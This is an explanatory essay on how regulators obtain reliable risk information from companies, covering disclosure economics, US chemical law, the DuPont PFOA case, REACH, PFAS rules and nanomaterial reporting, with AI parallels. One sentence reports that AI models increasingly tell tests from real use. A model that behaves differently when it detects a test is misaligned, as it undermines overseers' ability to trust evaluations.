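# How governments and international bodies get reliable information from companies about the future risks of new technologies

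## Why companies know more than governments about new technologies

Governments regulate chemicals, vehicles, aircraft and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). They depend on the company that makes a new product in these fields for much of what they know about it. The company ran the experiments, recorded what failed and heard the first complaints. An official deciding whether to allow the product, or an international body deciding whether countries need a common rule for it, usually starts with far less information. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows things relevant to a decision that the other does not.

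Most information asymmetries do little harm. A baker knows more about the oven than the food inspector does, but the inspector can still check the bread. Information asymmetries are a problem when the possible harm is large and outsiders cannot reproduce the company's knowledge, as with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned research review, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Almost nobody can spend that much to check a competitor's or supplier's claims. Developers know what data they trained the model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves.

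Once a product is on sale, outsiders can learn about it from users' complaints, academics who take it apart and rivals who look for faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that none of these signals exists for internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, often before or without public release. Regulators then have no independent way to learn which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Much the same is true of a chemical that has not left the laboratory or a car that has only been driven on a private track, and design changes cost least at these stages.

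### Withheld, unstudied and unknown

It helps to ask why a given piece of information is missing, because the remedy depends on the answer.

Companies withhold some of the information they have. For example, a company may not share a test report, but an authority with the right legal power can demand it.

Other information does not exist yet because the company has not run the study that would produce it, though it could. For example, a chemical company may not have tested whether its solvent damages the liver, or an AI company may not have tested whether its model helps a novice hack into a bank. An authority cannot get this information by demanding documents. It has to order the study, run the study itself, or change the company's incentives so that the company runs it.

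Some information is unknown to everybody. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input to an AI model leads to a particular output, and current tests do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release. Bengio and colleagues rightly distinguish such gaps in the science from information asymmetries, since a developer could not fill the gaps by disclosing all its files.

All three can occur in one product. Experiments have shown that a developer can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. A company can withhold whether it applied such a filter. Nobody knows whether the filter worked in a particular model until someone tests it. Existing methods may not be able to show how the model represents whatever it did learn about biology.

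When an official asks about a hazard and a company answers "we have no evidence of that", the official cannot tell whether the company is withholding a bad result, never looked, or looked as hard as anyone could and found nothing. Much of the difficulty in getting reliable information from companies comes from this ambiguity.

### Evidence of harm that has not happened yet

People can measure past harm by counting injured patients, wrecks and insurance claims. For a new technology, these counts are at or near zero, which may mean that the technology is safe or only that it has not been in use for long.

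*Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015), published by the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an organisation in Lausanne that advises on risk policy, names nanotechnology and synthetic biology as technologies whose consequences science and experience cannot yet describe. Ordinary risk assessment, which projects the size and frequency of losses from earlier losses, does not work on them. Even good knowledge of each separate step may not produce a reliable forecast. If events can branch at five points and an analyst knows which branch has an 80% chance at each, the most likely path through all five still has a probability of only about 33% (0.8⁵), so the analyst's best single forecast would be wrong about two times in three.

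Tests can partly substitute for experience. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard tests, so the scores alone would not have revealed the change. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it was.

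*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that policy should draw not only on observed harms but also on modelling, simulation, comparison with earlier technologies and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. This seems right, but the further ahead an authority looks, the more it depends on the companies it is supposed to oversee. Anyone can read a coroner's report, but a useful simulation needs the company's data, and an adversarial test needs access to the company's system. Near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so, are probably the best evidence about the future that the past provides, and usually only the company saw them.

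Waiting for better evidence about a technology can make it harder to control. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, described this problem in his 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can still change it easily but does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so. Later, Collingridge wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, other industries, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, which Collingridge called entrenchment. He treated scale as a separate obstacle. He examined nuclear power, large irrigation schemes, prefabricated tower blocks and the American space shuttle for signs of it: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence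 on special infrastructure. Technologies like these are slow and expensive to correct if building them turns out to be a mistake.

AI policy faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Rules written too early may be useless or harmful, but rules that wait for conclusive evidence may come after the damage is done. The dilemma is worse because the best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law takes years.

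Collingridge wanted decisions that people could reverse, and did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. He advised society to keep several technical options alive, prefer those with low fixed costs, and favour designs in which mistakes show up quickly and cost little to fix, even if that means giving up some economies of scale. Some critics say he drew too sharp a line between early and late, since much of the steering happens in the middle of development. That criticism allows a more hopeful reading of the dilemma. If a company knows something alarming in year two that the public would otherwise learn in year ten, getting the company to disclose it informs the public while the technology is still easy to control. This works only for information that somebody has or could get, so Collingridge's advice is still the better guide for what nobody knows.

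### Why companies hold back, and where they have a point

The most familiar reason is that companies keep trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Recipes, manufacturing processes and methods of training a model can all be trade secrets. An owner cannot recover a secret once it is out, and companies would have less reason to pay for research if they expected to lose the results to rivals. Authorities therefore accept confidential business information, which a company gives them with a request not to share or publish it.

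Information that is commercially valuable is often also relevant to safety. A toxicologist needs to know a chemical's exact identity, but a competitor could use the same information to copy it. Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether secrecy is justified, because they cannot see what is being withheld. Bengio and colleagues accept that AI developers have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, including intellectual property and security, but add that this secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

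Competition also affects what companies study. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one, and governments that see a technology as a contest between nations are reluctant to slow their own firms down. Firms in this situation don't have to hide anything, because they move on to the next product before the question comes up. But competition is also a large part of why useful products arrive at all, and a rule that makes a careful firm's results available to its careless rivals penalizes the careful firm.

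Security is a stronger objection to disclosure than companies' critics sometimes allow. A precise account of how a model can help someone make a pathogen, or of an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, is itself dangerous. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that companies give the public high-level or redacted summaries, and give regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive details through secure channels of the kind auditors already use. This answers most of the security objection to telling governments. But it also makes the regulator's computers worth attacking, and a company may fairly ask how well the regulator defends them.

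Fear of liability also discourages firms from recording hazards, because a memo about a hazard can be used in court years later as proof that the firm knew. Lawyers have good reason to advise against writing such memos, and a legal system that treats firms most harshly when they have investigated a hazard is flawed. The threat of paying damages is still one of the main reasons firms take care. In AI that threat is unclear, because harm is hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread over the developer, the firm that built the application, the business that deployed it and the user. Bengio and colleagues note that another reason is the lack of full public information about how companies manage risk. The secrecy that fear of liability encourages therefore makes liability harder to establish.

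Public-records laws, such as the American Freedom of Information Act, are a less obvious obstacle to companies sharing information with governments. They let anyone, including a journalist, a plaintiff's lawyer or a competitor, request documents that an authority holds. They normally exempt trade secrets and confidential commercial material, but a company cannot be certain how an official or a judge will apply the exemption years later. It may therefore send a less detailed file or offer a conversation instead of a document. The laws exist so that citizens can check information that regulators and the industries they regulate would otherwise keep between themselves, and each promise of confidentiality slightly weakens that check.

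The last barrier is on the government's side. Some authorities lack staff who can frame the right question or understand the answer, and some lack the power to ask. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs certain facts to show that it has jurisdiction over a system, but has no authority to obtain them until it has shown this. When a few specialists hold most of the expertise, an authority can also adopt their mistakes. Genus and Stirling give the example of Kehoe, the leading scientific expert on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for an incorrect limit on safe exposure. Governments do have a reason to keep staffing thin. Many emerging risks never materialise, as IRGC observes, and a government that hired a full team for each one would waste most of the money.

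### Why silence does not give firms away

A well-known argument in economics implies that these barriers should matter much less than they do. It goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. If everyone reasons this way, firms gain nothing by staying silent, so they disclose even when no law requires it.

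*Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) summarises the logic as a chain that starts with the safest products. Suppose products come in five equally common safety grades, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), that each firm knows its grade and can prove it, and that buyers value a silent firm's product at the average grade of all silent firms. If no firm discloses its grade, that average is 3, so grade 5 firms gain by disclosing theirs. The average among silent firms then falls to 2.5, and grade 4 firms also gain by disclosing. It falls next to 2, so grade 3 firms disclose, and then to 1.5, so grade 2 firms do too. Only grade 1 firms are left, and buyers can infer their grade from their silence.

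The chain holds only under several conditions, one of which is that firms can prove what they claim. If nobody can check a claim of grade 5, every firm will make it, and it will carry no information. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, states that results of this kind depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. A company's financial accounts are fairly close to verifiable, but with current tests, a statement that a new AI model poses no serious risk is not.

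The unravelling also requires outsiders to be sure that the firm has the information. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) began the line of work that drops this assumption, and the same five grades show the effect. If 50 of 100 firms have tested their products, with ten at each grade, the other 50 have nothing to disclose, and their products are worth 3 on average. A tested firm with a bad grade can now hide among them. If firms with grades 1 and 2 stay silent, the average among all silent firms is about 2.6. That is more than either group would get by disclosing, while firms with grade 3 and above still gain by disclosing. The unravelling therefore stops with 20 firms staying silent about products they know are poor, and outsiders cannot distinguish them from the 50 untested firms.

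Disclosure itself may also cost a company money. Dye calls information proprietary if releasing it could change the company's future earnings, and considers the reasons for withholding such information obvious. A finding that a technology is hazardous fits this definition especially well.

Real audiences are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A regulator facing a new technology rarely gets such feedback.

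Letting firms stay silent can change what they build as well as what they disclose. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a firm choosing between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, an average of 3. The firm wants observers to value its project highly, but they cannot see which project it chose, and it may not obtain proof of the outcome. If observers expect the safe project, they assume that a silent firm lacks proof and value its project at 4. The firm can then gamble, hide a 0 and still be valued at 4, or reveal a 6 if it has proof. With a 50% chance of having proof, the gamble brings an expected valuation of 4.5. Observers anticipate this, so the only stable result is that the firm gambles, observers expect it to, and the average value is 3. The model covers the project's payoff and not harm to third parties, so it doesn't directly address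 public safety, but it suggests that disclosure rules also affect how much risk firms take.

### A firm that prefers not to know

In the example of the five grades, luck determined whether a firm had tested its product. In practice, firms choose whether to test, and a hypothetical case shows why an honest firm might choose not to.

A firm may choose not to study whether its product is hazardous because it expects to lose less money without the study. Suppose a study costs $1m and has a 20% chance of finding a hazard, and reporting the hazard would lose the firm $50m in sales. The expected cost of studying is $1m plus 20% of $50m, or $11m. If the firm does no study, there is still a 20% chance that the hazard exists. Outsiders would trace an existing hazard to the firm in 30% of cases, and the firm would then pay $100m. The expected cost of not studying is therefore 20% of 30% of $100m, or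 $6m.

Now suppose that firms that report get some protection, which cuts the reporting loss to $20m. This could be confidential handling or a safe harbour, which is a legal promise to spare them certain penalties if they report under set conditions. Studying then costs $1m plus 20% of $20m, or $5m. That is less than the $6m cost of not studying, so the firm studies. It would do the same for any reporting loss below $25m.

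These calculations assume that a firm that finds a hazard early fixes it at no further cost and faces no later liability for it. The results depend heavily on this assumption, as the last row below shows.

| Situation | Expected cost of studying | Expected cost of not studying | Does the firm look? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $11m | $6m | No |
| Protection cuts the reporting loss to $20m | $5m | $6m | Yes |
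| The government pays for the study, no protection | $10m | $6m | No |
| Outsiders trace 60% of hazards, no protection | $11m | $12m | Yes |
| Reporting loss of $20m, but the 30% risk of paying $100m remains | $11m | $6m | No |

Paying for the study barely helps, because the study is not the main expense. Better detection by outsiders works as well as protecting companies from liability, which is a reason to fund independent scientists and accident investigators even where companies cooperate. Protection that covers the report but leaves the company's existing liability in place achieves nothing in this case.

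If the firm does not look for hazards, it does not breach a duty to report known ones. Yet in 14% of cases (20% times 70%) the product has a hazard that nobody ever traces, and the people it injures bear the losses. A duty to report only known hazards can even make matters worse. If the firm could find and fix the hazard without telling anyone, it would look, because doing so would cost only $1m, although the authority would learn nothing.

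### The means available

Bommasani and colleagues describe their approach as "trust but verify". Governments have roughly six ways to get reliable information from companies, and they often combine them.

- Voluntary reporting means giving information to an authority without a legal duty to do so. It is quick and cheap, and the company chooses what to include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's promise that "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" about a dangerous model, and gives it half marks for vagueness.
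- Compulsory reporting is a legal duty to give an authority specified information, with a penalty for failing to do so. It reaches what the drafters thought to specify.
- A request for information is a formal demand by an authority for named documents or answers, made under a legal power. The authority has to know enough to name them.
- In direct testing the authority, or someone working with it, examines the product. For AI this includes pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer examine a model before release. Testing can fill gaps that the company left unstudied.
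- An outside investigation sends independent people into the company to read its records, question its staff and try out its controls.
- Employee reports come from people who have seen the problem at work. They can alert an authority to something it did not know to ask about.

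## Chemicals: compulsory reports and claims of confidentiality

The United States has relied mainly on compulsory reporting for industrial chemicals since 1976, when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). The act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) three main sources of information. Companies had to notify EPA at least 90 days before they began making a new chemical. EPA could issue a regulation, called a test rule, requiring companies to test a chemical. Under section 8(e), companies had to tell EPA immediately if they obtained information reasonably supporting the conclusion that one of their chemicals posed a substantial risk to health or the environment. The act also protected confidential business information.

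The notice reached EPA before the company had made the chemical in any quantity, but it only had to include what the company already knew. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that the act did not require companies to test a new chemical before sending the notice, and that they generally did not. In 2009 GAO put the number of new chemicals at about 700 a year and found that 85% of the notices lacked any health or safety test data. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), a campaign group, reports that 67% of notices contained no test data, 85% no health data and more than 95% no data on harm to wildlife.

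EPA filled the gap with computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from that of structurally similar chemicals. In 1994, GAO described the results as mixed. EPA argued that the models only had to pick out candidates for further testing and that they tended to err on the side of caution. This is a reasonable use of a rough model, as long as the agency can then get the tests done.

### Evidence needed to get evidence

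Before EPA could require a test, it had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies produced it in large quantities and substantial amounts reached people or the environment. It also had to show that existing data were insufficient. Often it could not meet these requirements, because the best evidence of risk comes from testing and companies usually hold the best evidence of exposure in their own files.

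The procedure was also slow. GAO's 2013 testimony *Chemical Regulation* reported that finishing a test rule took three to five years. Companies then took another two to two and a half years to do the tests, so EPA might wait more than seven years for a result. The problem was worst for chemicals already on the market when the reviews began, because companies did not have to send EPA a notice for them. By 1994 EPA had reviewed the risks of about 2% of these 62,000 chemicals.

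Congress could reasonably have wanted EPA to reserve testing for chemicals that gave some cause for concern, since many new chemicals never sell in quantity and a fixed set of tests costs as much for a commercial failure as for a success. Its mistake in the original design was to make EPA prove the concern with information that the agency mostly did not have.

Confidentiality claims limited what EPA could do with the information it received. GAO found in 2009 that about 95% of new-chemical notices contained at least one such claim. A single confidential line was enough to put a notice in that count, so the figure doesn't measure how much information companies withheld. Companies could make claims easily and EPA did not routinely challenge them, so GAO could not tell how many were justified. State environmental officials who could have used the data were unable to get much of it. By 2006,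 according to GAO, chemical companies had expressed interest in helping EPA find ways to share confidential data with other organisations under safeguards. Some of the claims therefore probably covered information that the companies did not much mind sharing.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The duty to report substantial risks avoids the circular problem because it applies to evidence that a company already has. But the company decides whether that evidence is serious enough to report, which weakens the duty.

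The chemical company DuPont had used PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) since 1951 to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant, near Parkersburg in West Virginia. PFOA is one of the per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of synthetic chemicals, some of which persist in the environment for a very long time. The amount of PFOA in a person's blood takes more than four years to fall by half. A 2005 memorandum that EPA (2013) later put online sets out what the company found and when.

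In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their children and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta, but it did not report this to EPA. In 1987 it understood that drinking water in homes near the plant contained more PFOA than its own community guideline of one part per billion. Further samples in 1988 and 1991 confirmed the finding, which DuPont also did not report.

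In May 1997, EPA used its powers under the plant's hazardous-waste permit to ask DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont answered a month later but left out the 1981 results, and EPA had no way to tell that the answer was incomplete.

The facts came out through a private lawsuit. Robert Bilott, a lawyer in a class action over contaminated drinking water around the plant, obtained DuPont's internal documents and sent copies to EPA in March 2001. EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. During settlement talks that winter, DuPont gave EPA 41 boxes of documents. EPA already had most of the contents but found three more toxicity studies that it considered reportable.

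| Information | When DuPont had it | When EPA got it | Who sent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA passes from a pregnant woman to her fetus | June 1981 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Tap water near the plant exceeded DuPont's guideline | 1987 | March 2001 | Bilott |
| Results for rats that inhaled three related chemicals | July and August 1997 | December 2004 | DuPont |
| Raised PFOA in the blood of twelve local residents | By early August 2004 | September 2004 | Bilott |

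DuPont claimed the identities of the three chemicals in the rat studies as confidential. Readers of EPA's memorandum can therefore learn that EPA considered the results evidence of a substantial risk, but not which chemicals were tested.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a penalty of $10.25m and to spend $6.25m on two projects, one of which studied whether nine of its commercial products break down into PFOA. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). The penalty was the largest administrative penalty EPA had ever obtained, but a small fraction of the maximum. The law allowed a fine of up to $25,000, raised to $27,500 in 1997, for each day that a required report was not made. For the placenta data alone, that came to $183.8m over 7,204 days.

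EPA had reasons to settle for so little. If a judge had decided that the missing placenta data did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the agency's own penalty policy would have cut the maximum for that violation to $6.1m. If the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have fallen to $16.6m. EPA's case over the drinking water was weaker still, because of an amnesty whose unclear terms could protect a company that had not reported. In 1991 EPA had invited companies to search their old files and settle past failures to report on favourable terms. It then amended the terms so often that the judge had "great difficulty making sense" of them and could not tell whether EPA had given up its right to penalise DuPont over the water.

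The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that DuPont settled without admitting liability. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005). DuPont had also argued that the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. This argument has some force, because a duty to report "substantial risk" leaves room for judgment. But EPA had no human data on the point, and DuPont had also left the same results out of its answer to a direct request.

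EPA said in its memorandum that reports from industry increased significantly after the first complaint. Deterrence is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it, because EPA gave no figures and wrote the memorandum to justify the settlement.

Even after a company has met its duty to report, EPA learns little from the notice until agency staff review it. In October 2025, EPA announced that it had cleared what it called "an extensive backlog" of section 8(e) notices awaiting review and routing within the agency, according to Bergeson and Hutton, two writers on chemicals law.

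### Making companies justify their secrets

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in June 2016. EPA can now require tests by issuing an order instead of writing a regulation, and in some circumstances it no longer has to find a risk first. It must also reach a decision on the risk of every new chemical. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* reports that before 2016 the agency reached such a decision for about 20% of submissions and dropped the rest from review, which let those chemicals go to market.

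The stricter duty has strained EPA. In 2023 GAO reported that EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10% of the time. That year the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found no assurance that the review process worked as intended. Companies lose sales because of such delays, including companies whose chemicals are safer than the ones they would replace.

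Since the 2016 law reversed the default, companies must justify most confidentiality claims when they make them. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Updates TSCA CBI Review Statistics* explains that within 90 days EPA must review every claim to keep secret the identity of a chemical already offered for sale, and at least a quarter of other non-exempt claims. Most claims lapse after ten years. EPA's *Expiration and Extension of Confidential Business Information (CBI) Claims* (2026) sets out the procedure for extending them. A company must apply at least 30 days before the claim lapses and justify it again, and EPA can then grant up to ten more years.

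The first results suggested that little had changed. EDF found that EPA had approved 97.8% of one early batch of claims in whole or in part, and complained that EPA had used the same one-sentence explanation 608 times. The later totals look different. Of 10,693 cases that EPA had decided, it approved all the claims in 6,483 (61%), denied all of them in 3,042 (28%) and split the decision in 1,168 (11%). Submitters withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. So in about four out of ten decided cases, a company asked for secrecy it could not fully justify to EPA. Some of these companies may have had a real secret but prepared the form badly, so the figure does not measure bad faith. It does partly answer the question GAO could not answer in 2013.

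EPA has been slower with older claims to keep the identities of chemicals secret. It had to review the claims for 4,805 substances, and it extended its deadline to February 2025 and then to February 2026, according to APA Engineering's *EPA's Ongoing Review of CBI Claims*.

The ten-year limit began to take effect in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *You Snooze, You Might Lose* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes companies' understandable concern that their trade secrets will reach competitors by accident. The employee who filed a claim in 2016 may have left, so EPA's warning may go to an account no one checks. Once a claim lapses, EPA can publish the material without further notice. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* (2026) predicts that the limit will affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027.

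Steptoe also describes a dispute over how to protect confidential information that companies have given EPA when it is sought in a lawsuit between other parties. In a case that EDF brought against EPA, a federal judge ordered the agency to produce about 84 complete new-chemical notices by 23 March 2026, with restrictions on who could see them. Arkema, one of the companies concerned, sued to stop the disclosure of its confidential material, arguing that the restrictions were too weak. EPA missed the deadline and asked the court to suspend the order.

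### No data, no market

The European Union took a different approach in 2006 with its chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), which follows the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties and hazards. The required data increase with the tonnage, which largely answers the objection that full testing would be wasted on chemicals that hardly sell. Companies had to register chemicals already on the market by staged deadlines, the last in 2018.

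Under the original TSCA, a company with no study had nothing to report and could still sell its chemical. REACH requires a company that lacks required data to produce them or give an accepted reason for leaving them out. For the chemicals of greatest concern, the company must also obtain permission, generally by showing that it can control the risks adequately. According to GAO's 2007 report *Chemical Regulation*, which compares the two systems, REACH also sets tighter limits on what companies may claim as confidential and requires more publication of chemicals' basic properties.

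Companies may file poor information even when filing is compulsory. When the European Chemicals Agency checked selected registrations in 2018, it found important safety information missing in about three quarters of them. The agency picks files it has reason to doubt, so that figure overstates the problem. But a broader German government review of registrations for the highest-volume chemicals, published around the same time, found that roughly a third fell short of the legal requirements. One common fault is a weak argument that a similar chemical's test results make a new test unnecessary. EPA's models rely on the same kind of inference, but in Europe the company selling the chemical makes the inference.

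The agency checks that a file is complete before issuing a registration number, but it examines the science in only a share of the files, usually after registration. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share from 5% to 20%. REACH made companies pay to produce the data, but the authority still has to pay for checking their quality.

### The PFAS reporting rule

In a defence bill for 2020, Congress told EPA to collect data on PFAS going back to 2011, under the same part of TSCA as EPA's one-time rule on nanomaterials. EPA's *TSCA Section 8(a)(7) Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements for Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* requires companies to report chemical identities and structures, uses, volumes, byproducts, workers' exposure, disposal methods and all existing information on health and environmental effects. At least 1,462 substances may fall under the rule.

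EPA completed the rule in October 2023, but companies have yet to file under it. The reporting period was due to open in November 2024. According to *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline* (Borst, 2026), EPA has postponed it three times, once under President Biden and twice under President Trump, because its outdated reporting website could not handle the expected volume. Congress provided $17m to update the system. When EPA announced the latest delay in April 2026, it also said it needed to read thousands of public comments on proposed changes to the rule. In August the Senate rejected a resolution to undo that delay, 48–50.

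Reporting must now start on 31 January 2027 or 60 days after a revised rule takes effect, whichever comes first (Clifford Chance, *EPA Further Delays TSCA PFAS Reporting Rule*, 2026). In early December 2026, the consultancy Sagentia Regulatory (2026) still expected reporting to start in early 2027.

Industry's strongest argument is cost. *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* (Bergeson, 2026) reports an estimate that complying with the 2023 version of the rule would cost companies nearly a billion dollars. Companies would have to reconstruct records from 2011 to 2022, and according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), they complain that even the 2022 data may not reflect what is in their products today. An importer of finished goods may never have known which chemicals a supplier's supplier used. And a file that combines a chemical's exact structure with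 its uses and volumes would be very useful to a competitor.

In May 2025 a coalition of chemical companies asked EPA to withdraw the requirements and start again with six exemptions, according to JD Supra's *The Delayed, but Not Forgotten, Disclosure of PFAS*. The coalition later withdrew its petition, but EPA's proposal of November 2025 contained five of the six: imported articles, impurities, byproducts, research chemicals and intermediates that never leave the production process. Instead of the sixth exemption, which was for small quantities, EPA proposed to exempt PFAS at concentrations of 0.1% or lower. It also proposed to cut the filing period from six months to three, according to Venable's *EPA Proposes Major Changes to TSCA* (2025).

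There is a decent case for exempting imported articles, since much of the data would be guesswork. The exemption for low concentrations is harder to defend. A concentration of 0.1% is a million parts per billion, while DuPont's guideline for drinking water was one part per billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because people do not ingest carpets or coatings as they do water. But when a product is made by the tonne, even a low concentration can add up to a large amount of a chemical that hardly breaks down.

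Despite its cost, the rule would correct one fault of section 8(e). Companies covered by it must hand over all existing health information, whether or not they consider the risk substantial, so they could not defend an omission as DuPont did, by disputing how serious the finding was. However, the rule does not require new studies, and it still relies on companies to search their files honestly. In 1997 EPA likewise asked DuPont for everything known about the toxicity of PFOA, and only a lawsuit revealed what was missing from the reply.

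## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting compared with compulsory registers

Between 2006 and 2017, the United States, Britain and France tried voluntary reporting, compulsory reporting or both for nanomaterials. EPA issued a one-time compulsory reporting rule, as it later did for PFAS, only after a voluntary programme had missed most of what was on the market. Britain also asked companies to report voluntarily, while France made reporting compulsory.

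Nanomaterials are substances with structures about 1 to 100 nanometres across (a human hair is at least 80,000 nanometres wide). They can be stronger, lighter or more reactive than the same chemical in larger pieces, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. Companies were already selling them in the 2000s, but a chemical known to be safe in its ordinary form might not be safe at this scale. Britain's environment department, Defra (2006), found "very little evidence" on the risks.

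### Two appeals for volunteers

Defra opened its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 and ran it for two years. The scheme asked companies and researchers for information on the physical and toxicological properties of the nanomaterials they worked with. The minister responsible, Lord Rooker, said it was "critical that as many companies and organizations as possible get involved", according to Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme*.

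Defra had received six submissions by April 2007. *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2007) reported that the department had contacted companies directly and believed more were on the way. Three more arrived by that September, and then none for at least eight months. The final count was eleven, nine from industry and two from academia, according to the blog CSEP Library (2009).

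EPA made a bigger effort, approaching more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations about its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which it launched in January 2008. In the basic part of the programme, companies had six months to send whatever they already knew about their materials' properties, hazards and uses, people's exposure to them, and the companies' own safety measures. In the in-depth part, companies would sponsor new tests.

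EPA's interim report, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2009), covers results up to 8 December 2008. By then, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to take part in the in-depth testing. Most submissions described the material and its use, but very few included a study of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. EPA was not certain that each participant had reported all its materials.

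EPA also estimated what it had missed, which regulators seldom do. It compared the submissions with a commercial database of nanomaterials for sale and with an inventory of consumer products that their makers advertised as containing nanomaterials. From all three sources it identified 91 existing chemicals that companies were probably selling in nanoscale form, of which the submissions covered 28. Each chemical can come in many forms, such as 10-nanometre or 20-nanometre particles. Counting each form separately, EPA concluded that companies had left about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market unreported.

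The 90% figure is a rough estimate. The two lists relied on sellers' own descriptions and included foreign suppliers and some products, such as cosmetics, that EPA does not regulate under TSCA. They also left out some suppliers and materials. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for the programme to have given a full picture of the market.

EPA nevertheless called the programme successful so far. The submissions did cover 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that governments had chosen for joint international testing, so EPA had heard about most of the materials that experts considered important. In *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data* (2009), the Environmental Defense Fund dismissed the results as limited information on a small fraction of the materials in use or development. The critics were right that the programme produced too little information on whether the materials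 were harmful, which was the most important question.

### Why so few firms answered

Cost explains companies' reluctance to join the in-depth part much better than their reluctance to join the basic part, which asked only for existing information. Toxicity tests are expensive, and a bad result would have hurt the firm that paid for it. EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. For the basic part, the expense was probably much smaller. EPA later estimated that completing a similar compulsory form would take about 107 hours, or roughly $7,700, which might deter a start-up but would be a minor expense for a large chemical company.

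Confidentiality is a weaker explanation than it may seem, because EPA let participants claim material as confidential business information, and many did. Some firms may still not have trusted EPA to protect it. When the British scheme opened, the environmental news site edie raised a related doubt about organisations that had paid for expensive research (*Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem*).

The firms that took part also gained very little from it. Better knowledge of nanomaterials would help the whole industry, including firms that sent nothing, and those firms faced no penalty. The same is true of the voluntary agreements under which some AI developers let governments test their models.

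Volunteering could expose a firm to regulatory risks that a competitor avoided by sending nothing. EPA found that 18 of the reported materials might count as new chemicals under TSCA and so require advance notice. Some of the 18 were still only research materials, but EPA followed up with several companies that needed to file. Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009) remarked that several participants should be relieved by EPA's disclaimer that the findings in its report were not official regulatory positions. When the programme opened, WilmerHale's *US EPA Asks Nanomaterial Firms to Submit Hazard and Exposure Data* (2008) had told clients to expect a review like the one EPA gives new chemicals, which can end in restrictions.

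EPA could hardly have promised to ignore a chemical that should have gone through review. The 18 materials show that firms had a reason not to take part, but not that this reason kept them away, because firms that never replied gave no explanation.

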